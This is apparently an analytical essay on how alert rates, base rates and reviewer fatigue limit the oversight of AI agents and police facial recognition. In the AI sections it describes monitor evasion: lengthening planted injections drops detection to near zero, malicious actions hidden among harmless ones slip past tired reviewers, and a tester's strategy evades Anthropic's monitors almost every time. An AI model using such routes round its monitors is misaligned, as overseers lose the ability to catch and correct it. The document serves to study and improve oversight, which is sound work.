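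The cases a detector meets in use may differ from those it was tested on. Abbasi and colleagues simulated unfamiliar tools by hiding a growing share of tool names from their detectors. As the share of familiar tools fell from 100% to zero, the sequence detector's false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. At that rate, even if it caught every attack, fewer than 3% of its alerts would be right at 2% prevalence, compared with the 23.8% calculated from the original test. Training the detector with some tool names hidden kept the false-positive rate between about 5% and 7%, so this weakness can largely be fixed.

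A detector without any such training can have the same problem. AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, uses a language model to check whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it caught 88% of the attacks on AgentDojo and 87% on AgentDrift. But it also flagged 3.8% of the harmless sessions on AgentDojo and 31.3% on AgentDrift. If 2% of sessions contained attacks, 32% of the flagged sessions would be real attacks at the AgentDojo rates, and 5.4% at the AgentDrift rates.

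People may also change what counts as critical. AgentDojo contains 2,294 sessions in which an attack succeeded, 4,987 in which an attack failed, and 392 without an attack. With an open Llama model, AlignmentCheck flagged 90% of the successful attacks and 21% of the failed ones. If only successful attacks are critical, its detection rate is 90%. If an overseer also wants alerts about failed attacks, the detection rate falls to about 43%, and the prevalence in the benchmark rises from 30% to 95%. Anyone who combined the 95% prevalence from one report with the 90% detection rate from another would be mixing the two definitions, and the resulting predictive value would not describe the detector under either.

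Attackers can deliberately lower the detection rate. The first of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors treats long replies from tools as a sign that a session is harmless, and an attacker who plants an instruction in a reply can also lengthen it. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to the planted text, this detector's detection rate fell from 77.1% to 3.3%, and the sequence detector's fell from 68.2% to zero. They did not check whether the longer injections would still fool the agent. If they did, and every attacker used the trick, the first detector would be almost six times as likely to flag a harmless session as an attack, so an alert would be evidence that the session was safe. Only one of the eleven evaluations in the audit tested attackers who adapt to the detector.

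Bayes' rule still holds for whatever rates apply to the traffic in question, but lowering only the prevalence in the formula is not enough to predict how a detector will perform elsewhere. Abbasi and colleagues recommend checking the threshold on local traffic before trusting the alerts.

### Is predictive value all that an overseer needs?

An overseer might leave the two conditional rates to the tester, because an overseer sees only the alerts and wants to know how many of them are real.

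But an overseer also answers for the critical cases that never raise an alert, and the predictive value doesn't include them. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) illustrates this. It tests whether language models can tell from the early, innocent-looking steps of a task that an agent is heading for something unethical. The researchers calculated each model's predictive value at a prevalence of 8%. They took that figure from the share of malicious requests in chatbot conversations because they had no better one for agents.

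When 8% of cases were unethical, all of GPT-5.4's alerts were correct (a predictive value of 100%), but it missed 31% of the unethical cases. Gemma3-27B missed only 14%, but its predictive value was 35%. Among 1,000 cases, 80 of them unethical, GPT-5.4 would catch about 55 and raise no false alerts, while Gemma would catch about 69 and raise about 128 false alerts. An overseer who looked only at predictive value would choose GPT-5.4 without learning that it misses about 25 cases. It may still be the right choice, depending on how bad those cases are. The researchers required a predictive value of at least 70% and a miss rate of at most 25%, and none of the seven models whose results they highlight met both conditions.

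A predictive value from one test is also hard to apply to another setting. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) reports "100% precision" for a monitor tested on 400 attack dialogues and 50 harmless ones in each case study. The monitor flagged none of the harmless dialogues, but with only 50 of them, its false-positive rate could still be nearly 6%. At that rate, more than 99% of alerts would still be real in a test with so many attacks, and fewer than 2% would be real if attacks made up 0.1% of dialogues. An overseer can work out the predictive value for their own traffic from the detection rate and the false-positive rate, as long as the cases are similar, but not from the predictive value in somebody else's test.

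Nor is there one predictive value that every overseer should demand. Suppose that responding to a real alert saves an amount B and responding to a false one costs C. Responding is worthwhile on average when

predictive value > C ÷ (B + C).

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) applies the same idea to a monitor that flags doubtful steps in a language model's reasoning. The flag prompts the model to reconsider, and a false flag does little harm if the model keeps its correct answer. The break-even point varied considerably between models, but in some cases the monitor would still improve overall accuracy even if more than 70% of its flags were wrong.

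Only 8.3% of our detector's alerts are correct, so there are about eleven false alerts for each true one. Responding to alerts is worthwhile if the benefit of catching a critical action outweighs the effort of checking those eleven false alerts. Stopping the deletion of a production database would easily justify that effort, provided the overseer still examines alerts carefully after seeing hundreds of false ones.

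## How much work do alerts make, and do people still respond?

Checking eleven false alerts for every real one takes time, and we can calculate how much:

review time = cases × [prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate] × minutes per review.

The square brackets contain the alert rate. The agent in our example performs 10,000 actions a day, so its overseer gets about 109 alerts a day, nine of them real. At five minutes each, the alerts take about nine hours a day, including eight hours and 20 minutes for false ones.

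If critical actions became half as common, the number of alerts would fall only from 109 to 104 a day, because nearly all alerts come from harmless actions. But doubling the agent's speed would double the work. Erbacher used the same multiplication, applied to network packets, to estimate a need for almost 37,000 analysts per shift.

The formula assumes that every review takes equally long. If the overseer can dismiss a false alert in five minutes but needs an hour to assess the damage after a real one, the nine real alerts alone take nine hours and the daily total rises to more than 17 hours.

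### How review capacity sets the threshold

Few organisations can hire reviewers to match whatever number of alerts a detector produces. They have a certain number of people, so they have to work backwards from the alerts those people can read. If the reviewers can read K alerts a day and the agent performs N actions, the highest false-positive rate they can afford is

f = (K ÷ N − p × d) ÷ (1 − p).

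The detection rate d also changes with the threshold. Under the normal-curve model used earlier, our detector offers these choices:

| Alerts read per day | Review time | False-positive rate | Critical actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 109 | 9.1 hours | 1.0% | 90% |
| 96 | 8 hours | 0.87% | 89% |
| 48 | 4 hours | 0.40% | 83% |
| 20 | 1.7 hours | 0.13% | 72% |
| 10 | 50 minutes | 0.04% | 60% |

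A team that raises the alert threshold until it reads about a tenth as many alerts still catches two-thirds as many critical actions, because the alerts it drops are mostly the weakest ones. If the team kept the old threshold and read 48 of the 109 alerts at random, it would find only about 40% of the critical actions instead of 83%.

One person working eight hours a day can read 96 alerts, so unless someone raises the threshold, 13 are left over each day. After a month the backlog is nearly 390, and anyone who reads the alerts in order will reach a new one four days after the detector issued it.

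Queues form even when the reviewer has time to spare, because alerts do not arrive evenly. Suppose they arrive at random, each review takes exactly s minutes, and reviews fill a share u of the reviewer's time. Queueing theory then gives

average wait before a review starts = s × u ÷ [2 × (1 − u)].

If each review takes five minutes, an alert waits an average of 2.5 minutes when the reviewer is busy half the time, 22.5 minutes when the reviewer is busy 90% of the time, and about two hours at 98%. Waits are longer when alerts come in clusters, as they did with Raghav's probe. An operator who needs quick answers therefore has to pay for reviewers who are idle much of the time.

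A serious incident produces the kind of cluster of alerts that overwhelms human overseers. Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures they worry about in multi-agent systems.

### What AI developers' reviewers read

The largest publicly known review operations are inside AI companies, where monitors watch the companies' own agents. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) estimate that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. People review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Reading all the flagged transcripts at five minutes each would take more than 200 full-time reviewers, and five minutes is probably too little for a transcript that may record hours of work.

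For these figures Pistillo and colleagues cite two of the company's own documents, a risk report from August 2026 and a later post on measuring the pace of AI development. The figure of 50 is older. It already appears in the risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview that Anthropic published in April, which also explains how the 50 are chosen. Language models first read the transcripts and flag suspicious ones. A second stage removes common kinds of false positive and summarises what remains, and researchers read "on the order of 50 trajectories per week". (A trajectory is the record of an agent's work on a task.)

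Anthropic writes on its Alignment Science blog that having people look through unflagged conversations raises privacy concerns and is impractical at the scale of modern deployments. Its method therefore summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries, which can also reveal harm visible only across many interactions.

In April the second stage removed 95% of the flags from one of the two main monitors. If it removed the same share of 100,000 flags, about 5,000 would remain, which is 100 times the 50 that people read. So the chance that a critical transcript reaches a person depends mainly on how well software chooses those 50, and there is very little evidence about that. Anthropic placed five transcripts from an internal attack exercise in one day's traffic, and the second stage surfaced four. With so small a sample, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share it surfaces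 is 28% to 99.5%.

In real use, Claude Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster by mistake. The monitors flagged both incidents, but the second stage did not pass either one to a researcher, probably because it filters mainly for the most dangerous kinds of behaviour. Anthropic says it would have liked to see them. It also says it regularly changes the second stage's filters without measuring how many real alerts the new filters discard.

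People at Anthropic read about 0.05% of the flagged transcripts. Pistillo and colleagues also calculate that they read 0.0001% or less of all transcripts, based on the company's statement that its monitors flag one or two in every thousand. The smaller figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a person who read transcripts at random would waste nearly all of that time. Neither percentage measures the share of critical transcripts that people see.

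Pistillo and colleagues infer from an account OpenAI published in March 2026 that 0.001% to 0.01% of the company's internal coding trajectories are escalated for review. This is ten to a hundred times the 0.0001% for Anthropic, but we cannot conclude that OpenAI's staff read more, because the OpenAI figure counts requests for review and the Anthropic figure counts reviews that people carry out.

How quickly people act matters as much as how much they read. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript, which is soon enough to reverse some kinds of damage or learn from a mistake, but too late to prevent either. In a September 2026 incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing three minutes later, yet the run continued for another two and a half hours. The delay came from whatever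 still had to happen before someone could stop the agent.

Pistillo and colleagues also imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags at once. At 50 reviews a week, clearing them would take 100 weeks. They accept that reviewers could speed up in an emergency. The team could also group flags with the same cause, so the 100-week figure is better read as an illustration of how little slack there is than as a forecast.

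Software can block an action without waiting for a person to respond. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for models trying to break out of a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and then alerts a person. The action is blocked even if the person responds late, but every false alert stops a legitimate task.

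### What 1,053 testers refused

At the opposite extreme, Claude Code used to ask the user about every action that no rule already allowed. We can think of this as a detector with a 100% detection rate and a 100% false-positive rate. Stopping a bad action then depends entirely on the user, and Anthropic measured how well this works in an experiment with paid testers.

The testers refused 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not that the study was about their approvals.

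Anthropic also reports that the classifier alone stopped 800 of the commands and the testers alone stopped six. The rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have caught few of the commands that the classifier missed. They refused 5.2% of those, compared with 14.6% of the commands it blocked, a difference too large to put down to chance. The commands the classifier missed were probably less obvious to people too. If either the testers or the classifier could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, six more than the classifier alone. If their errors had been independent, the testers would have added about 16.

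Fatigue or habit seems to explain the fall in refusals over a session, from about 17% to about 5%, but may not explain all of it. Anthropic does not say how many testers were in each group or whether the timing of the dangerous prompt was randomized. If it wasn't, the testers who reached their fiftieth prompt before the dangerous one appeared may have been those who clicked fastest from the start.

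Without a refusal rate for harmless prompts, we also can't tell whether the testers became worse at recognising danger or more willing to approve prompts in general. In real use, people refuse about 3% of prompts. If the testers had refused harmless prompts at that rate, their d′ would be about 0.8, meaning they could distinguish dangerous prompts from harmless ones, but poorly. If they had refused both kinds equally often, their d′ would be zero, meaning their refusals were unrelated to danger.

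The artificial setting may have made the testers careless, but Anthropic's figures show that real users also avoid the prompts. Almost half of the active command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they evidently do read some requests. Plans may get their attention because they come up less often than permission prompts and are more likely to need changing.

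### False alerts and rare targets

An overseer who sees only alerts is better placed than those testers, who had no sign that one prompt in the session differed from the rest. Human-factors researchers have studied this situation for decades. In *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings*, Meyer (2001) distinguished two ways of depending on a warning system. Compliance means acting when the system raises an alert, and reliance means not acting when it doesn't. We expect false alerts to reduce compliance and missed events to reduce reliance.

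Compliance and reliance were not fully separate. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley had 32 students do a tracking task while watching for system failures with an imperfect alerting aid. An aid prone to misses reduced only reliance. An aid prone to false alerts reduced both compliance and reliance, and it hurt overall performance more than the miss-prone aid did.

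Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, pooled 35 data points from 20 studies and estimated that an aid with a reliability below about 70% was worse than no aid. Reliability here is roughly the share of all cases the aid gets right, so the 70% figure, which is often quoted as a minimum standard for alerts, doesn't limit the share of alerts that are false. Our detector meets that standard because it gets almost 99% of cases right, but 92% of the alerts its overseer receives are false.

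*Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) is closer to the case where most alerts are false. Students received alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and about nine in ten roughly matched their response rate to that share. Someone who did this with our detector would respond to about one alert in twelve. If they chose which alerts to respond to at random, the detector and the overseer together would catch 7.5% of critical actions. Real overseers can look at the evidence before deciding, so this is close to a worst case.

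Hospital wards come nearest to our example. Drew and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm for 461 intensive-care patients over 31 days. There were more than 2.5 million, including 187 audible ones per bed per day. Of 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms that experts checked, 88.8% were false. (The denominator is alarms, so the matching figure for our detector is 91.7%.)

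That study counted alarms but did not measure whether nurses ignored them. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) measured response times in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*. They filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours. No action was needed for 87% of clinical alarms in intensive care and 99% on the ordinary ward. Nurses responded more slowly to an alarm when they had heard more of these nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours. The alarms were not randomly assigned, so a busy shift could have caused both the alarms and the delays.

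People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even without any false alerts. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did. Later experiments by Wolfe's group traced this mainly to the threshold for reporting a find rather than to sensitivity. People who rarely find anything need more evidence before they report a find.

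The effect also occurs among experts at work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read only those 100 cases in one session, so that half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

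Critical actions make up 0.1% of the full stream but 8.3% of our detector's alerts. If the results from visual search carry over to reading agents' actions, which nobody has shown, an overseer would miss fewer critical actions among the alerts than in the full stream. Reducing false alerts would then help people recognise the real ones as well as save time, but the workload formula only counts the time.

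### Do false warnings really weaken the response?

In *False alarms and close calls* (2007), Barnes and colleagues argued that there was only weak evidence for a "cry wolf" effect, the familiar idea that people stop responding to weather warnings after too many false alarms. They also argued that counting every warning without a tornado as a failure was too crude. A tornado that passes a few miles away is a false alarm in the statistics, but people nearby may see it as a close call that justified the warning. An earlier study had found that South Carolina residents who went through unnecessary hurricane evacuation orders in 1996 were not much less willing to leave the next time.

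Two years later, Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) presented contrary evidence. They compared American tornadoes in areas with different false alarm ratios, holding other factors constant. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. They did not observe how people responded to warnings, so the link to behaviour is an inference, and some other difference between the areas could explain some of the extra deaths and injuries.

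Air traffic controllers coped with frequent false alerts in one study. Wickens and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, examined 495 alerts from five control centres, about 45% of them false. Controllers left more alerts unanswered in the centres with more false ones, but the study found no sign that the unanswered alerts were real or that controllers responded later to real ones. Controllers had often begun to separate the aircraft before the alert.

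I don't think these findings contradict each other, because the people in them had different means of checking an alert. Controllers can see the traffic themselves, so they can disregard a false alert. A household under a tornado warning usually cannot check until it is too late, and a nurse in another room has to walk to the bedside. An overseer of AI agents who gets the evidence with each alert is more like the controller if there is time to read it, but with 109 alerts a day there may not be. The share of false alerts also differs, from 45% in the control centres to about 90% in intensive care and in our example.

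### A model in which more review is less safe

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns fatigue into a formula and asks how many actions a guard should send to a person. The guard gives each action a risk score, lets it run if the score is below a threshold and otherwise sends it to a reviewer. After ℓ reviews, the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (ℓ − C) once ℓ exceeds C,

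and 1 before that. C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 actions, then loses two percentage points with each further one, and from the 65th on catches only a fifth of the dangerous actions.

Dangerous actions can get past the guard if it sends too few actions to the reviewer, and past the reviewer if it sends too many. Turan ran the model on 125 coding-agent actions and found that the least danger got through in total when the guard sent an intermediate number to the reviewer.

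| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send for review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan acknowledges that this is a simulation, not a study of people. The formula assumes that reviewers tire, so it was almost certain to show that overloading them does harm. The simulated reviewer also never takes a break. The percentages mean little outside the test set, which is full of deliberately difficult cases. It counts 83 of the 125 actions as dangerous, 52 of them only because they called for approval, which is why the safest share is as high as 64%. If one action in a thousand were critical, the safest share would be far lower.

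The tester study is the closest thing to real data on such a curve, and it fits only partly. Refusals fell as prompts accumulated, but they started at about 17%, far below the perfect score a fresh reviewer has in the model.

An attacker could exploit the same fatigue. In a second simulation, Turan hid one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. When the guard sent 88% of the harmless actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that sent 26% kept the success rate at zero until about 100 harmless actions, but by 250 it did no better than the first. So a lower false-positive rate delays the attack without preventing it. Both guards correctly sent the malicious action for review, and the attack succeeded when the tired reviewer approved it.

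### What the detector and the person catch together

A real alert prevents harm only if somebody responds correctly and in time. So

system detection rate = detector's detection rate × share of its real alerts that people act on correctly and in time.

The two-stage formula from earlier also applies when the second stage is a person. If our detector catches 90% of critical actions and the overseer acts on 70% of the real alerts, the system catches 63%. It misses 37%, almost four times the detector's 10%. Even a perfect detector would only reduce that to 30% if the overseer's response rate stayed the same.

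The tester study shows how low the product of detection rate and response rate can fall. If the classifier had passed its 937 catches to the testers instead of blocking them, and the testers had answered as they did in the study, the system would have stopped 137 of the 1,053 commands, or 13%, even though the classifier caught 89%. Testers would no doubt have refused more often if the prompts had been marked as dangerous, but the study did not measure how much more often, which is the figure an operator needs.

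The formula also shows when a more sensitive threshold is a mistake. In our example, catching 95% of critical actions instead of 90% raises alerts from 109 to about 260 a day. The gain disappears if the larger load reduces the share of real alerts that people act on by more than about 5%, for example from 70% to 66%. A loss of that size seems plausible, given how sharply nurses and testers seem to slow down or give in as the load grows. Checking for it takes only an estimate of the response rate at each load, not a fatigue curve.

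The system is more likely to catch at least one attempt when there are several. If it catches each attempt with probability D, independently of the others, it catches at least one of k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − D)ᵏ. A 63% chance of catching each attempt gives a 95% chance of catching at least one of three. Anthropic uses similar reasoning when it argues that a misaligned model would probably act more than once and so leave evidence. The weak point is the assumption that the system's chance of catching one attempt is independent of the others. When a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitors, the best strategy evaded them almost every time. An agent that knew that strategy could repeat it without becoming much easier to catch.

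Testers can measure the system detection rate directly by counting how many seeded cases lead a person to take the right action. Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies report the share of seeded flaws that get past both monitors and reviewers. They point to American airports, where software projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Such tests probably overstate the detection rate somewhat, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. Frequent seeding also makes critical cases less rare, and the mammogram study suggests that this alone would lead people to miss fewer of them. Seeding often may therefore improve oversight, but the measured rate might not hold if the seeding stopped.

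Apollo Research has run test attacks on the automatic reviewers of Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who read what the companies' monitors flag.

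## How have ambiguous figures misled people who judge a system?

Seeded tests of a whole system are rare, so outsiders usually have to judge a detector by the percentages its operator publishes. In several documented disputes, the two sides made opposite claims from the same record because they chose different denominators or treated unresolved cases differently. The records do not show how many readers drew the wrong conclusion. None of these disputes concerns formal certification, in which an independent body attests that a product meets a standard, so they are not evidence that ambiguous rates have misled certifiers.

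### One year of facial recognition in London

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) films people in the street and uses software to compare each face with a watchlist of people it is looking for. The software alerts nearby officers when the similarity score passes a threshold. The critical case is a person on the watchlist walking past, and the unit of decision is a face.

In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition system scanned 3,147,436 faces and raised 2,077 alerts, 10 of them false. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (2025) describes this as an "exceptionally low false alert rate of just 0.0003%", which is the number of false alerts divided by the number of faces scanned. False alerts made up 0.48% of all alerts, a figure about 1,500 times as large, because the system scanned about 1,500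 faces for every alert.

Both figures are correct. A passer-by who was not on the watchlist had about a 1 in 315,000 chance of setting off a false alert. An officer who received an alert had about a 1 in 208 chance of approaching the wrong person.

The Met did not invent its denominator. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), part of the official guidance for police in England and Wales, defines the "false alert rate" as the people wrongly flagged divided by everyone who passes the camera. (Strictly, that includes people on the watchlist, but so few of them pass that it makes almost no difference.)

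A figure can mislead when people repeat it without its definition. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), which briefs members of both Houses, reports that 2,067 of the Met's 2,077 alerts were true and gives the false-positive rate as 0.0003%, without saying that this rate is a share of faces, not of alerts. A member who calculated the rate from the alerts would get 0.48% and might conclude that one of the figures was a mistake. In the same briefing, POST warns that the "error rate" of live facial recognition can rise by up to 9.3% outside a test environment, but doesn't specify which error it means or whether 9.3% means percentage points.

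A false-alert rate per face can sound low even when most alerts are false. The College of Policing explains its definition with an example in which one person in 1,000 sets off a false alert, a rate of 0.1%. At that rate, the Met's cameras would have raised about 3,150 false alerts in the year alongside the 2,067 correct ones, and 60% of all alerts would have been false. The Met's actual rate per face was about 300 times lower.

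The Home Office set a target of 0.1% for false alerts in a trial at the port of Holyhead, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition for immigration enforcement*. One row of the Home Office's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026) lists 2,038 faces, no alerts and an "incorrect alert rate" of 0. If the denominator is alerts, that rate is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. If it is faces, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.15%, which is too high to show that the deployment met the target. All eight deployments together scanned about 7,500 faces without a false alert, which supports a rate of at most 0.04% if the faces were independent.

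### The critics' denominator

The choice of denominator mattered far more when most alerts were false. Big Brother Watch (2023), a group that campaigns against police facial recognition, gives the example of a deployment at Oxford Circus in February 2020. The cameras scanned 8,600 faces and raised seven false alerts and one correct one. The false alerts were 0.081% of faces and 87.5% of alerts. Big Brother Watch argued that the Met's method, which divides false alerts by faces scanned, could make a system look accurate even if it never found anyone. With 17 false alerts and no correct ones among 100,000 faces, the error rate would be 0.017%.

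That objection is fair, but the group's own headline figure was also misleading. The group reported that 85% of the Met's matches since 2016 had been false, which was accurate for the whole period but a poor guide to the system the police were using by 2023. Its table lists 150 false alerts and 27 correct ones (the text gives 25), and 95 of the false alerts came from one event, the 2017 Notting Hill Carnival. Between January 2022 and May 2023, only 3 of 19 alerts (16%) were false.

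Small numbers also explain the large improvement that the South West Londoner reports, a 99.36% fall in the share of false alerts, from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The only 2020 alerts in Big Brother Watch's table are eight from a single deployment at Oxford Circus. The system has clearly improved, but eight alerts are too few to measure the improvement to four digits.

Now that few alerts are false, critics object instead that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest (Big Brother Watch, 2025). The Met's 962 arrests are 46% of its 2,077 alerts, so if an alert is correct only when it leads to an arrest, more than half were wrong. But the watchlist also includes people whom the police want to check on. One alert led officers to a registered sex offender who was using a private browser in breach of a court order, and he went to prison. Under the Met's definition, an alert about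 such a person is correct even if he has complied with the order and the officers let him go.

The two sides also weigh a false alert differently. The Met reports that officers did not stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes and arrested none of them. The critics point to Shaun Thompson, whom the cameras misidentified in February 2024. Officers held him for 30 minutes and demanded his fingerprints, although he had shown them identity documents.

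### The same rate per face without a single correct alert

A trial that the British Transport Police began at London stations in February 2026 closely resembled Big Brother Watch's hypothetical system, which raises false alerts and never finds anyone. By June the police had scanned more than 330,000 faces, with one false alert and no correct one, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). One false alert in 330,000 faces is 0.0003%, the rate the Met had called exceptionally low.

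Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* reports later totals that journalists at Liberty Investigates obtained. By the end of July, the cameras had scanned more than 500,000 faces in 18 deployments and had still produced only one alert, which was false. The trial had cost more than £320,000.

The Metropolitan Police ran a pilot of similar size in Croydon, south London, from October 2025 to March 2026. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* quotes the force as saying it scanned almost half a million faces with "just one false alert". The force's own *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026) reports more than 170 arrests.

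| | Met, year to September 2025 | Met, Croydon pilot | British Transport Police trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 3,147,436 | Almost 500,000 | Over 500,000 |
| False alerts | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| False alerts per face | 0.0003% | 0.0002% | 0.0002% |
| Arrests from alerts | 962 | Over 170 | 0 |
| Share of alerts that were false | 0.48% | Under 1%, if each arrest followed a separate alert | 100% |

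The rate per face is the same in Croydon and at the stations, although the Croydon system led to an arrest every 35 minutes and the station system led to none.

The 100% comes from one alert, so it is much weaker evidence than the lack of correct alerts. The Met had a correct alert for about one face in 1,500. At that rate, the transport police would have had about 330 correct alerts. Getting none by chance is practically impossible, so the two systems or the people who walked past them must have differed in some way.

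The software probably didn't cause the difference. The British Transport Police (2026) use NEC's NeoFace M40 algorithm and rely on tests of it commissioned by the Met and South Wales Police. A spokesperson told Biometric Update that the force began with "a more limited watchlist" and was deliberately enlarging it. The spokesperson also said the figures exclude other arrests officers made during the deployments, because no alert led to them.

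A short watchlist would explain the lack of correct alerts, since the software can recognise only people on the list. It would also make the equal false-alert rates per face harder to interpret. The software compares each face with every image on the list, so a list a tenth as long produces about a tenth as many comparisons that could raise a false alert. If the transport police's list was a tenth as long as the Met's, one false alert in half a million faces would mean a higher error rate per comparison than the Met's, though one alert is too few to establish a difference.

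But there could also have been no correct alerts because poor or badly positioned cameras made the system miss watchlisted people as they walked by. We can't tell from the published totals whether no watchlisted people were there or the system failed to recognise them.

### Alerts that nobody confirms

The Met's low share of false alerts also depends on how officers classify the alerts they cannot check. The College of Policing distinguishes a "confirmed" alert, where an officer has spoken to the person and established who they are, from one judged only by comparing the two images.

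The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) has separate columns for confirmed and unconfirmed alerts. Up to 16 October, it lists about 2,880 alerts from roughly 4.6 million faces. Officers confirmed about 2,800 as true and 17 as false. They classified another 49 as "true unconfirmed" and none as "false unconfirmed", so every alert they classified without confirming was recorded as true.

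| Treatment of the 49 unconfirmed alerts | False alerts | Share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|
| All true, as recorded | 17 | 0.6% |
| All false | 66 | 2.3% |

The true figure is probably close to the first row, because more than 99% of the alerts that officers did confirm were correct. Still, the unconfirmed alerts deserve some suspicion, because the software raises a false alert when two people look alike, and an officer comparing the same two images may make the same mistake. Big Brother Watch reported in 2023 that its observers had seen people set off alerts and walk on without being stopped, and that the police sometimes recorded these matches as true.

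Missing data can also look like a good result. The row for Bromley on 29 September lists seven alerts and has zeros in all four columns for classifying them, yet it gives a "false alert rate" of 0%. Four of the seven alerts led to arrests, so this looks like a clerical omission, but a reader who sees only the 0% would think that officers had checked the alerts. The row for Uxbridge on 1 October gives one false alert among 12,308 faces as 0.00008%, when the correct figure is 0.008%. Somebody seems to have put a percent sign after the fraction without converting it, which makes the rate look a hundred times lower. The error is easy to find only because the Met publishes the counts.

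Unresolved alerts made a much bigger difference in the Met's early trials. Fussey and Murray of the University of Essex (2019) observed six of these trials and counted 42 alerts. Staff rejected 16 as not credible, and officers lost four people in the crowd. Officers stopped the other 22 people, eight of whom had been matched correctly. Those eight were 36% of the people stopped but 19% of all alerts. The share of all alerts could be as high as 29% if all four people lost in the crowd were also correct matches.

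### What street records leave out

The Met's record omits misses, because nobody checks the faces that raise no alert. The detection rate behind the 2,067 correct alerts in the year to September 2025 could therefore be 90%, which would mean the cameras missed about 230 watchlisted passers-by, or 50%, which would mean they missed 2,067.

Public claims about accuracy usually leave this out. In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, the Commissioner calls the technology "highly accurate" and cites 12 false alerts from more than three million faces. Sampson, a former government commissioner for surveillance cameras, cites "accuracy ratings higher than 99.99%" in *Can police facial recognition regulation bring meaningful reform to biometric surveillance?*, which also describes the transport police's trial. He is right that false matches are rare,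 but a system that recognised nobody would score just as high.

The College of Policing's guidance offers a remedy, a seeded test in which the police put officers and staff on a "Blue Watchlist" and have them walk through the crowd past the cameras. Such a test at the stations would have shown whether the transport police's cameras could recognise anyone. People trying to avoid the police can cover their faces or look down, so the test may overstate how often the cameras recognise them.

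The record also doesn't show whether false alerts fall unequally on different groups. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* (2025) reports that eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were black. Big Brother Watch called this disturbing, and the Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Eight out of ten has an exact 95% interval of 44% to 97%, so chance would not readily explain the imbalance unless black people made up at least 44% of the passers-by. London's overall population can't be used to estimate that share, because the cameras worked mostly in selected areas. Nobody can calculate it afterwards either, because the system immediately deletes the biometric data of people who set off no alert.

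### Gunshots without evidence

Most alerts from gunfire detectors are unconfirmed, compared with a small share of the Met's. The result for gunfire detectors therefore depends almost entirely on how unconfirmed alerts are counted.

ShotSpotter, a system made by the American company SoundThinking, uses microphones on buildings and lamp posts to locate sounds that may be gunshots, and alerts the police. The company has claimed an accuracy of 97% and a "false positive rate" below 0.5%, based on data from all its customers. Edgeworth Analytics, a consultancy that the company hired, reviewed and supported the figures. The calculation treats an alert as correct unless the police report that it was wrong. So, roughly,

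published rate = share of alerts that are false × share of false alerts that the police report.

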